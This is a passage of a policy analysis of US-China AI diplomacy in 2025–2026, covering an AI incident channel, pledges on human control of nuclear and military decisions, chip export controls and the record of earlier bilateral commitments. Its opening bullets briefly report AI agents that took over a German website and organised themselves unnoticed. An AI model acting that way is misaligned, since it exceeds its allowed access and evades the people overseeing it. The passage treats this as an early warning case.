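- The attack on Hugging Face involved American models and was plainly serious. American officials might not have thought it threatened national security, and China had no obvious stake in it beyond wanting to know that such a thing was possible.
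- The agents that took over a German website did modest damage, so the case might fail both tests. It was nonetheless an early sign that agents could organize themselves without anyone noticing, which is the kind of warning another government would most want.
- A criminal gang that used a downloaded Chinese model to shut down an American hospital would meet the test of seriousness. Beijing would have no way to know about it until the Americans called.

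An alert also depends on someone telling the government, and a channel that connects two ministries within minutes will not help much if a ministry first learns of an accident from the news. OpenAI and outside researchers described the July attack in detail only in late August, and the takeover of the German website became public months after it happened. Neither of the September texts requires companies to report anything to their governments.

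Neither government has yet said who will staff the channel or how it would respond to an alert, and Berkowitz found it unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. The channel only loosely resembles the Cold War "red telephone" to which some commentators have compared it. An official who sees thousands of unfamiliar programs attacking a network may not know which company made the underlying model or who, if anyone, is running it, whereas a leader who called about a missile launch knew what the weapon was and who owned it.

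These problems can be solved. But if the incident channel takes as long to set up as the cybercrime hotline did, it will open in late 2027, and AI models will have changed by then.

### Why the Treasury leads

The administration has not publicly explained why the Treasury leads talks on AI. Habit probably explains much of the choice. Bessent and He have led the trade negotiations since May 2025, when the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* named them, along with Greer, as the representatives for future discussions. With a summit days away, adding AI to their meeting was easier than creating a new delegation and finding it a Chinese counterpart of the right rank. The Treasury's work with the banks on Mythos also gave it some claim to the subject.

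The drawback is a shortage of technical knowledge among the negotiators. The US government's specialist AI testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and Kratsios's office coordinates science policy. On the Chinese side, Ding oversees AI policy, while He is responsible for the economy. Bessent and He can agree to compare testing methods, but others will have to do the technical work. In Geneva, both delegations had plenty of technology officials but too little political backing. The 2026 talks have the reverse problem, which is probably the better one to have, because ministers who want a result can bring in experts.

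### Chip controls before Shenzhen

Having the Treasury lead the AI talks also helped keep export controls separate from them. During the Beijing summit, CNBC asked Bessent about reports that Washington had approved sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to China. He said he knew nothing about the approvals and that the Commerce Department made such decisions. Such an answer, if true, gives a negotiator a polite way to avoid bargaining over chips.

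The September texts do not mention chips in connection with AI, but He Lifeng almost certainly raised export controls during his day with American trade officials. Unlike in Geneva, the Chinese could make that complaint in the trade part of the talks and still discuss AI safety. This partly offsets the risk that putting AI inside trade talks will tie AI safety to trade disputes.

On 16 November, however, six days after Bessent's speech and three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the United States announced that it would further restrict Chinese access to advanced AI chips from Nvidia and other American companies, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, counted the new restrictions among the sources of fresh friction before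 the meeting, along with the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

It is unclear whether Washington timed the announcement to gain leverage or one department acted without much thought for another's diplomacy. The second could easily happen, since Commerce handles chips and the Treasury handles AI talks. China did not cancel the summit, and Xinhua's account of it contains a general call to address each other's economic concerns but no complaint about chips. In 2024, by contrast, Beijing suspended nuclear consultations over American arms sales to Taiwan.

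China had more to lose this time. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, Xi was hosting that week's Asia-Pacific summit, and Chinese officials wanted the AI talks. China's restraint in Shenzhen, though encouraging, therefore doesn't show how Beijing would react to stricter controls when it needed less from Washington.

### "Minimum guardrails" and no global rules

Xi and Trump met for an hour on 19 November. According to the Chinese readout, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout attributes no remarks on AI to Trump, whereas in the September readout, he endorsed cooperation on it. The declaration the two presidents issued with Putin the same day does not address AI.

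The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave NBC that day. According to BigGo Finance, he said that both leaders had a strong interest in the subject, that it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, and that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The quotations may be translations back into English, so the exact wording is uncertain, but the main points are clear enough.

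Trump could have meant the incident channel, the exchange of testing methods, or the pledge to involve humans in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent announced the next day, as AsiaOne reported. The headlines about an agreement on guardrails therefore described an attitude more than an agreement. Trump's tone had nevertheless changed since September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

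EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also used the trip to tell the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. He had made the same point at the United Nations in September. After the Washington summit, Kratsios supported the dialogue with China but warned that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

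These positions are consistent, because a bilateral channel can exist without any global rule, but they limit where the dialogue can lead. If American and Chinese testers agreed on a good way to check a model before release, the natural next step would be to recommend it to other countries, and China would want to do that at the United Nations. An American delegation under Kratsios's instructions probably could not take that step. The two sides could more easily agree on what each will tell the other, because that creates no rule for other countries.

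### The round promised for November

The AI exchange promised for November had still not taken place by 17 November, according to EconoTimes. There appears to be no public report of it since then.

The officials may still have met. The September exchange took place during another meeting, and the next one could have too. Bessent, who travelled to Shenzhen with Trump, had said beforehand that the meeting there would advance the new dialogue. Neither government has defined an "exchange", so either could count a conversation in Shenzhen as one and say the promise was kept.

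But the lack of reports about a second round gives some reason to doubt that it took place. Chinese state media reported the New York exchange within a day, and China's commerce ministry disclosed a 13 November video meeting of the new Board of Trade six days later. Chinese officials had treated the AI talks as a prize, so they had good reason to publicize a second round. If the round was delayed, one possible cause is the new chip restrictions. Another is that the same few officials had to prepare for a summit in Shenzhen, the Board of Trade's first meeting and another summit in Miami within about five weeks.

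The Geneva round took six months to arrange, so a delay of a few weeks would mean little by itself. But the September texts set no later date by which the officials must meet, so a delay would matter more.

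## Human control of weapons: Lima 2024 and Shenzhen 2026

Economic officials run the AI dialogue and negotiated the incident channel, but neither the dialogue nor the channel was designed for armed forces. Chinese and American presidents have made two commitments on weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that statement. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in 2026, Bessent announced a broader promise about military decisions, but China's account of the meeting does not include it.

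### The sentence from Lima

Biden had two months left in office when he met Xi on 16 November 2024, during an Asia-Pacific summit. According to the White House readout, they affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that military AI carries potential risks and that their countries should develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

China published two accounts of the meeting. Its formal readout, which appears beside the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, uses the same words about nuclear weapons, except that the presidents "stressed" the need for human control instead of affirming it. The readout doesn't mention military AI or the risks of AI systems. A foreign ministry spokesperson covered both in a separate summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting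 Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Both governments have therefore published the statements on nuclear weapons and military AI.

Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considered the statement the only notable development in the American readout, which otherwise resembled the one from Woodside.

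The sentence on nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI, so readers have to infer the connection from the surrounding sentences. It also doesn't name officials to work out the details. Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. China had suspended the nuclear consultations that July, and the two governments had not held AI talks since May, so no official forum was available to pursue the subject.

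### What the sentence leaves to software

A decision to use nuclear weapons comes near the end of a long process, and the Lima wording covers only that decision.

Much of the earlier work is early warning, in which satellites and radars look for missile launches and software separates real ones from fires, rocket tests and equipment faults. Either country could let AI do all of this without breaking its promise. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and one from a nearby submarine arrives much sooner, so a president who wants to fire back before the warheads land may have only minutes to decide. China traditionally planned to survive an attack and retaliate afterwards. The Pentagon believes China is now preparing part of its force to launch on warning, which would put Chinese leaders under the same time pressure.

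Software can also list possible responses, estimate how many people each would kill and predict the enemy's reply. A leader who picks one of three options has made the decision, but the person or software that drew up the list has already excluded all the others. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. The Lima sentence permits AI to assist in this way.

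The sentence also does not specify which human must be in control. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. A modern version could use AI to judge whether the leaders were dead, and it would arguably still comply if a person carried out the launch. A government might even claim that a leader had already made the human decision by approving an automatic response in advance. That would stretch the meaning of "control" a long way, but the text does not rule it out.

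For conventional weapons, the presidents promised only to be prudent. They did not require human control over drones, air defences or cyber operations, although a conventional attack could start a nuclear war, especially if it hit radars or command posts that also serve nuclear forces. American and Chinese security experts addressed this gap in a September 2026 proposal that builds on the Lima statement. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes the kind of case they had in mind, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and the two governments have only minutes to decide how to treat it.

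### A false alarm

Suppose the United States and China are in a tense dispute over Taiwan, and one of them has an AI warning system that combines satellite and radar data. The system detects 99 of every 100 real attacks and raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Intelligence officers put the chance of a nuclear attack on any given night at one in 10,000. One night, the system reports five incoming missiles and displays "99 per cent" beside them. The country's leader has eight minutes to respond.

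Over 10,000 such nights, there would be on average one real attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about ten false alarms. The chance that this alarm is real is therefore about one in 11, or 9 per cent. The 99 per cent on the screen is the share of real attacks that the system detects, but a frightened person with eight minutes could easily take it for the chance that missiles are coming. If the intelligence officers had put the nightly risk at one in 100, the same alarm would be real about nine times in ten. The chance that an alarm is real thus depends heavily on the officers' earlier estimate, which an AI system may also have helped to prepare.

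Whether the leader orders a launch or waits, a human has made the decision and the country has kept its Lima promise, even if the leader only approved a machine's mistake.

Similarly, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines.

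Petrov could compare the satellite data with radar, and he knew that the satellites were new and not very reliable. An AI system that merged satellite and radar data into one estimate might hide the disagreement between them. Officers would also be less inclined to doubt it after years of correct reports. But better software might have recognized the reflections and never raised the alarm, so AI in early warning could also reduce the danger.

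Human control is therefore a matter of degree. It is stronger when the person in charge can see the evidence behind a warning, check the warning against an independent source and take time to doubt it, but the Lima sentence does not require any of these.

### How China came to agree

The United States, Britain and France had already adopted the principle. In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review used similar words that October. The word "informing" extends human control to the warnings and advice that a leader receives, which the Lima sentence leaves out.

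The United States wanted other countries to adopt the principle too, although in 2023 it had dropped the clause from its declaration on military AI to attract more signatories. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the three Western promises. China did not make one, and at a conference in Seoul that September it declined to endorse a document on military AI that contained the broad "informing and executing" wording. Two months later, Xi accepted the narrower sentence in Lima.

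This sequence suggests that Beijing objected more to the scope or origin of the Western wording than to the principle itself. Chinese officials were already aware of the danger in 2021, when a position paper quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) warned of "strategic miscalculation" and escalation from military AI. Lonergan adds that China sees AI as a possible threat to the Party's rule, which gives its leaders a domestic reason to want machines under control.

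China does not seem to have publicly explained why it waited, but its conduct on other nuclear questions suggests some likely reasons. A promise about every action that informs a decision would have invited questions about warning systems that China is still building and prefers to keep secret. Chinese diplomats regard a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first as far more valuable, and might not have wanted to give Washington a lesser promise without it. They had also long resisted joining rules that others had written, such as the missile export guidelines, but that objection did not apply to a sentence agreed between the two presidents.

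Unofficial talks such as the Brookings and Tsinghua series had given Beijing people who knew the subject and the American arguments, but there is no public evidence that they persuaded Xi. The timing probably mattered more than these talks. Biden wanted to emphasize stability during the presidential transition, according to WBHM's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*. Xi could give him a result while conceding very little, and show the incoming administration that China was willing to make agreements.

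### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he rephrased this as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". According to AsiaOne, he counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's Asian trip.

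These versions would allow different things. Both navies have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. A strict rule about "any military decisions" could require a person to approve each burst, which would make the guns nearly useless. A rule about "major military actions" would probably allow them, but Bessent did not define "major", and a government could argue over whether a drone attack on a single airfield qualifies. The version about launching an operation is the weakest, because thousands of people prepare any large operation and it is hard to think of one that starts without a human involved.

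"Involved" is also weaker than "control". An officer who watches a screen while software selects and attacks targets is involved but may have no realistic chance to intervene.

China's readout does not mention military decisions. It contains only a general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control, which Xinhua places between a passage on drugs and telephone fraud and one on Taiwan. The readout attributes the remark to Xi alone, although it records a joint agreement on the action plan for relations.

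Xi had used almost the same words in Washington two months earlier. In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the phrase about human control comes just before a call for "people-centered" AI that serves human progress. Lonergan thinks the September phrase echoes the Lima statement. The wording is similar, but the September passage is about AI in general, and Chinese officials could have repeated the nuclear sentence.

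| Wording | Who has published it | Weapons covered | Does it reach warnings and advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over actions "informing and executing" nuclear decisions (2022) | The United States, Britain and France | Nuclear | Yes |
| Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lima) | Both governments | Nuclear | No |
| "Prudent and responsible" development of military AI (Lima) | Both governments, but not in China's formal readout | All | Only as general caution |
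| Humans involved in military decisions, no autonomy in major actions (Shenzhen) | Bessent, in an interview | All | Unclear |
| AI "always remains under human control" (Shenzhen) | China, as Xi's own remark | None named | Unclear |

Neither government appears to have published an agreed text of the military pledge. That doesn't prove Bessent wrong, since China's formal readout after Lima also left out military AI and a spokesperson then confirmed the point. But no similar confirmation seems to have followed the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent was in Shenzhen with Trump and is unlikely to have invented the agreement. Perhaps Xi made his general remark about human control, or agreed when Trump raised weapons, and the Americans took this as a promise about military decisions. Even if both presidents were sincere, Chinese and American commanders would have no text to tell them what the pledge required.

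Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, though in the same interview he called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Competition could well affect it, because as AI systems get faster, a commander who waits for a person to approve each action may lose to one who does not. Both armed forces will feel that pressure most in a war.

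### Whether such pledges matter

Critics have a strong case against the Lima sentence as it stands. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so leaders give up little by renouncing the idea. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the opening paper of a University of Pennsylvania project, observes that governments have found this scenario "relatively easy to disavow" but have made no formal commitment to renounce it. The United States only restated its own policy, in a weaker form than in 2022. China, whose top leaders keep tight control of nuclear weapons, probably didn't have to change anything either.

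The pledge is nearly as hard to verify as the 1998 promise not to target each other. An inspector watching a launch exercise would see an officer turn a key but could not tell whether the officer had weighed the evidence or simply followed the computer's instructions. Computer records could show when a person approved an order, but the government that kept them could alter them, and few governments would let a rival read them. Training manuals would show more about how far officers may question a warning, but they are secret too.

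The most persuasive argument on the other side is that the principle is easier to agree on now than later. Keeping the promise requires no sacrifice today but may become difficult once AI systems are fast enough to tempt generals to remove people from the process, and dropping it then would mean breaking a public promise. Sullivan called the Lima sentence a first step towards dealing with a long-term strategic risk, which is a fair description if other steps follow.

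Lonergan says the AI dialogue and incident channel are not arms control, because they have no means of verification or enforcement. She thinks it more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are supposed to make rivals less opaque to each other. By that standard, the Lima sentence can have value without verification, but by itself it does little to reduce opacity, because neither side learns anything from it about the other's warning systems, procedures or training.

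More detailed promises may be more practical than sceptics assume. Perry World House argues that armed forces absorb AI slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years, despite the common objection that the technology changes too quickly for diplomats. Because companies developed much of it, many standards and testing practices are already partly public, and governments could refer to them without revealing a classified programme. This works better for promises about a model's reliability than for promises about how a president receives nuclear advice, which has no commercial equivalent.

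The two governments have not used the opening so far. In December 2024 the US Congress added to its annual defence act a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. Lawmakers had been working on the provision before Lima, so the summit did not cause it. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation in a war between great powers. China tested a missile over the Pacific that July, for the third time since the 1980s. None of this breaks the pledge, but more options for limited nuclear use would complicate the choices of a leader in a hurry, who would be more tempted to rely on software for advice.

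It is hard to say whether the Lima commitment will last. Neither government is known to have withdrawn it during the tariff war of 2025, the first serious crisis after it was made. Bessent's announcement would extend it to other weapons, if Xi agreed to what Bessent described. But outsiders cannot observe compliance, and Trump, Xi and Putin did not repeat the Lima sentence in their Shenzhen declaration on nuclear dangers.

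### The conferences on military AI

The United States and China have become less willing to make such promises in larger groups. Since 2023, governments have met at three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), each of which produced a nonbinding document. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first document, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China.

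The United States and China both declined to endorse the declaration at the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements and noted that this was the first REAIM document that neither country supported. Only 35 of the 85 countries present had signed when the summit closed, according to a Beijing Daily report summarized in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

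*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) cites attendees who said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Beijing Daily reporter wrote that the United States refused for strategic reasons, to avoid "binding international rules", but the document was not binding, so this cannot be the whole explanation. China's delegate spoke of openness, cooperation with all countries and the benefits of military AI in peacekeeping and humanitarian assistance, none of which explains why China would not sign.

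Both governments may prefer bargaining with each other to signing conference documents. A bilateral promise gives each of them something from its main rival, whereas a conference document also commits them in front of dozens of countries that have no comparable forces to restrain. China's record supports this reading, since it accepted in Lima part of what it had refused in Seoul. RSIS thinks it unclear whether there will be another REAIM summit. Trump rejected global AI regulation on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), so his administration is unlikely to put the Shenzhen pledge into a wider declaration.

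## What made commitments last or fail

The table compares eleven US-China commitments. "First crisis" means the first serious political dispute, on any subject, after the two governments made the commitment.

| Commitment and form | Precision | Can the other side see a breach? | Cost of breaking it | Body responsible | First crisis | What happened then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science agreement, 1979: signed, renewable | General framework | Yes, a lapse is public | Less joint research | Science officials and agencies | Tiananmen, 1989 | Continued; renewed in narrower form in 2024 |
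| Nuclear laboratory exchanges, 1994: arrangement between laboratories | Approved list of topics | Yes, visits stop | Loss of contact | Weapons laboratories | Taiwan Strait, 1996 | Continued, then collapsed in 1999 |
| Missile export pledge, 1994: joint statement | High for whole missiles, low for parts | Partly, through intelligence | Sanctions, often waived | Foreign ministries | Taiwan Strait, 1996 | Sales of whole missiles stopped; sales of parts did not |
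| Promise not to target each other, 1998: presidents' announcement | High | No | None | None named | Belgrade bombing, 1999 | Renewed in 2009 |
| Telephone links, 1998 and 2008: agreed procedures | High after 2015 | Yes, at once | None | Leaders' offices and defence ministries | Belgrade bombing, 1999 | Jiang took no call for days; later calls also failed |
| Maritime safety meetings, 1998: signed agreement | High on meetings | Yes, a missed meeting | None | The two militaries | Belgrade bombing, 1999 | Interrupted, then resumed |
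| Encounter rules, 2014–15: memorandum | Detailed, with exceptions | Yes, to the other crew | None | The two militaries | Trade war, 2018 | Still in place; risky intercepts rose, then fell |
| Commercial cyber pledge, 2015: parallel readouts | High | Often, on victims' computers | Threat of sanctions | Police and security ministries | Trade war, 2018 | US accused China of a breach; talks lapsed |
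| Nuclear consultations, 2023: readouts | Low | Yes, a missed meeting | None | Foreign ministries | Taiwan arms sales, 2024 | China suspended them |
| First AI talks, 2023: parallel readouts | Low | Yes, a missed meeting | None | White House staff and China's foreign ministry | None before they stalled | No second round |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024: parallel readouts | Narrow | No | Embarrassment, if anyone found out | None named | Tariff war, 2025 | No known withdrawal |

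Of the table's columns, form comes closest to separating the commitments that lasted from those that failed, but none does so completely. The science and maritime agreements, the most formal texts here, are both still in use, while three of the four promises recorded only in readouts have lapsed. But governments tend to sign formal texts when they expect to keep them, so the formal agreements may have lasted because they were easy to keep rather than because they were formal.

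### Wording, visibility and penalties

Precise wording seems to have helped with missiles, but not with the cyber pledge or defence calls. Chinese companies stopped selling the weapons that the 1994 statement defined but kept selling the parts it left vague. The cyber pledge was just as precise, but American evidence indicates that China broke it. The 2015 procedure for defence calls sets deadlines in hours, yet China's defence minister refused a call in 2023. The science agreement is among the vaguest commitments in the table and has lasted longest.

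A definition helps most when a government has already decided to comply, because its officials then know what to stop. A reluctant supplier can also use the definition to work out what it can still sell.

Governments have broken commitments even when the other side could easily see it. Unanswered telephone calls, which the caller notices at once, are one of the most common failures in the table. The two pledges that nobody can check, on targeting and on nuclear decisions, have no recorded breach, but that does not show that the governments kept them. Visibility matters mainly because it lets the other side respond, which it may not do. American analysts saw signs of missiles in Pakistan in 1992, but officials took eight years to conclude that complete missiles had arrived.

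Penalties have a better record. American sanctions or indictments came before the two clearest changes in Chinese conduct, the end of sales of complete missiles and the fall in hacking. Yet the science agreement and the maritime meetings lasted without any penalty.

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suggested why both can be true. They argued that governments keep most of their agreements because most require little more than the governments would have done anyway. An agreement that requires real change gives governments a reason to cheat, so it needs a penalty large enough to offset the gain from cheating. The US-China cases fit this argument fairly well. Annual meetings require little of either government, but giving up missile sales or stolen designs costs money. Chinese compliance was weakest where Washington waived the penalty or, as with the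 2018 tariffs, imposed one that would have stayed whether or not the hacking stopped.

### Mutual benefit

The most plausible general reason commitments last is that both sides benefit, but this explanation is also the easiest to misuse. It is circular if the only evidence of benefit is that the agreement lasted. A fair test needs evidence, from before the outcome was known, that both sides stood to gain.

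China had its own reason to maintain the science agreement, because Deng wanted American research for China's modernization from the start. It did not see the same benefit in the telephone links. Chinese strategists openly objected that hotlines make American operations near China safer and therefore more likely. American officials thought the links benefited both countries, but Chinese officials disagreed.

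The laboratory exchanges count against this explanation. Both countries wanted nuclear material better guarded, and the work was going well when the Cox Report ended it. The benefit was real but technical, and few politicians in either country could have described it. Five years later the Bush administration still would not put the word "beneficial" in a letter. So it probably isn't enough for both sides to gain, and someone with power also has to be willing to defend the gain in public.

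### Offices and routine meetings

Permanent bodies with regular meeting schedules did not prevent any of the interruptions. China cancelled the maritime meetings in 2022, although a treaty-like text requires a meeting every year. The cybercrime dialogue had ministers, guidelines and a working hotline, but it still lapsed. The promise on targeting has no office, but both governments renewed it after 11 years.

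Talks are easier to restart when they have an established routine. When Biden and Xi restored military contacts in November 2023, the maritime agreement was still in force and already set out who would meet and how, so officers only had to set a date. The AI talks had no standing arrangement to meet, so each round after Geneva required a new decision, and nobody made one.

The right officials also have to meet, which is awkward for the two defence establishments. Pete Hegseth went to Beijing with Trump in May 2026, the first defence secretary to accompany a president to China. He talked with Defence Minister Dong Jun at the banquet but seems not to have held a separate meeting with him. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* attributes this to a long American effort to avoid treating China's defence minister as the secretary's equal. The minister ranks below the leaders of the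 Central Military Commission, so the reluctance has a basis, but it leaves the secretary without an obvious counterpart.

### The leaders' personal stake

Presidents are good at starting and reviving commitments, but less good at making them outlast their time in office. Talks on the defence telephone link, for example, dragged until George W. Bush raised it with Hu Jintao. Obama had personally threatened the cyber sanctions, and the cyber dialogue met only once under the next administration. The science agreement, by contrast, has lasted through eight American presidents, most of whom paid it little attention.

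Both governments now describe US-China relations in unusually personal terms. In November 2026, Bessent said the relationship between Trump and Xi defines relations between the countries, Newsroom America reports. Foreign Minister Wang Yi called the two men's pattern of contact "the most valuable strategic asset" in US-China relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Xi greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which Ng says Xi had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

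That last remark also describes the arrangement's weakness, since Trump's term ends in January 2029. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The texts reflect that attempt, but so far officials still have to set up most of what they describe. Specialists in a Stanford forum, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, had already considered the promise of the channels announced in May uncertain.

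### Linkage

Both governments cancel talks over unrelated disputes. Washington cut military contacts after Tiananmen. In 2018 it withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise because of Chinese bases in the South China Sea, and in February 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing because of a Chinese balloon over the United States. China has cancelled talks more often, usually over Taiwan. It broke off missile talks in the early 1990s, talks on several subjects in 2022, and nuclear consultations in 2024.

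American officials tend to regard this as irresponsible, since talks about accidents and nuclear risks protect both countries. They also see it as a demand they can't meet, because the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 makes it American policy to supply the island with defensive arms. In 1982 the Reagan administration also assured Taiwan that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about the sales. If an administration delayed a sale to save a round of talks, it would give China a say over the next sale too.

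Beijing, by contrast, treats mutual respect as the basis for talks on any subject. After the September 2026 summit, Wang Yi explained the agreed formula of "respect, fairness and reciprocity", saying that respect includes respect for each other's territorial integrity, core interests and major concerns. On this view, a US arms sale to Taiwan damages the basis for talks. If Chinese officials carried on as usual afterwards, they would also be signalling that Washington can make such sales without consequences.

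China has had few ways to penalize the United States for the arms sales other than cancelling meetings. It cannot stop the sales, and it has little to gain from sanctioning American arms manufacturers that it doesn't buy from. Cancelling a meeting is public and easy to reverse, and it does China little harm.

The Chinese case has some force, partly because Washington has not always met the standard it asks of Beijing. American officials asked Li Shangfu to meet Austin while keeping Li under sanctions, and in the 1990s they made satellite licences depend on China's missile exports. But Beijing's reasoning works badly for crisis communication, because a line that stops working whenever one side feels disrespected will be unavailable in most of the crises it was set up for.

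The September texts may intensify the dispute. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), commits both countries to stable relations "on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and China's list has the same phrase. Nothing suggests that the White House accepted Wang's definition of respect, but Chinese officials can now cite an American document when they object to a sale. In a speech six weeks later, Bessent used "balance and reciprocity" instead, perhaps to avoid this problem or because he preferred to talk about trade.

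Beijing suspends cooperation selectively. In 2022 it suspended work on subjects where Americans were asking for more, but did not stop trade. In 2024 it suspended nuclear consultations from which it had gained little, yet renewed the science agreement five months later. The best guide to whether talks will survive a quarrel is therefore which government wants them more, and the stated connection between the talks and the quarrel is a much weaker guide.

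The events of 2026 support this. Trump's summit in Beijing went ahead in May because both presidents wanted it, despite provocations that might each have prevented a meeting in another year. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists them. The State Department had sanctioned three Chinese companies over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. The Treasury had sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, and Beijing had ordered companies not to comply. A White House memorandum had accused Chinese organizations of "industrial-scale" theft of frontier AI. Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges against the mayor of a California city for acting as an agent of China.

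China may also have less need to cancel meetings in protest than it used to. In 2025 it answered American tariffs by restricting rare earth exports, and supplies to American industry fell. Such restrictions give it a stronger way to object, but it is too early to tell whether Beijing will use them instead of suspending talks or do both, since neither summit of autumn 2026 followed a large arms sale to Taiwan.

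Some of the failed commitments in the table would have failed even if they had been kept separate from Taiwan and trade. The laboratory exchanges collapsed over espionage, and the first AI talks stalled while Beijing was still willing in principle to continue. The maritime meetings have lasted even though they are closely tied to the Taiwan dispute, since many of the ships and aircraft they cover operate near the island.

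### What Washington and Moscow managed

The best-known research on informal agreements grew largely out of the Cold War. The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in 1991 that governments choose informal agreements because they are quick, need no ratification, attract less attention and are easy to change. The same qualities make them easy to abandon. An informal agreement should therefore last when neither side would gain much by leaving it and both expect to keep dealing with each other.

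The Soviet-American hotline of 1963 met those conditions. During the Cuban missile crisis, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. Eight months later, the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva to set up a direct teleprinter link. Operators at both ends tested it every hour, so each government could see every day that the other was still staffing its end.

The Washington-Moscow hotline was first put to serious use in June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first message. Three days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the line to explain that the American aircraft heading towards the scene were going only to investigate. Johnson had an obvious reason to write, because Americans too would have suffered if Soviet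 commanders had misread those aircraft.

Like Johnson's message, the US-China call that worked, in 2020, told the other side that no attack was coming. Chinese leaders may be more willing to answer a call that offers reassurance than one that makes a complaint, but they can't know which it is until they answer.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is closer to the everyday problem of two militaries operating near each other. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American and Soviet aircraft had been passing dangerously close to each other, ships had bumped, and both sides had made threatening manoeuvres. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The agreement requires ships to take steps to avoid collisions and to stay out of the other side's formations. It also requires surveillance ships to keep a safe distance from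 what they are watching.

Naval staffs negotiated the U.S.–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement in two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to practical discussion away from political attention. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it at the Moscow summit. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it was one of nearly a dozen agreements signed there and attracted far less notice than the missile treaties. Naval officers then ran it. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) considers this one reason it succeeded, since some of the same men might have to apply the rules at sea.

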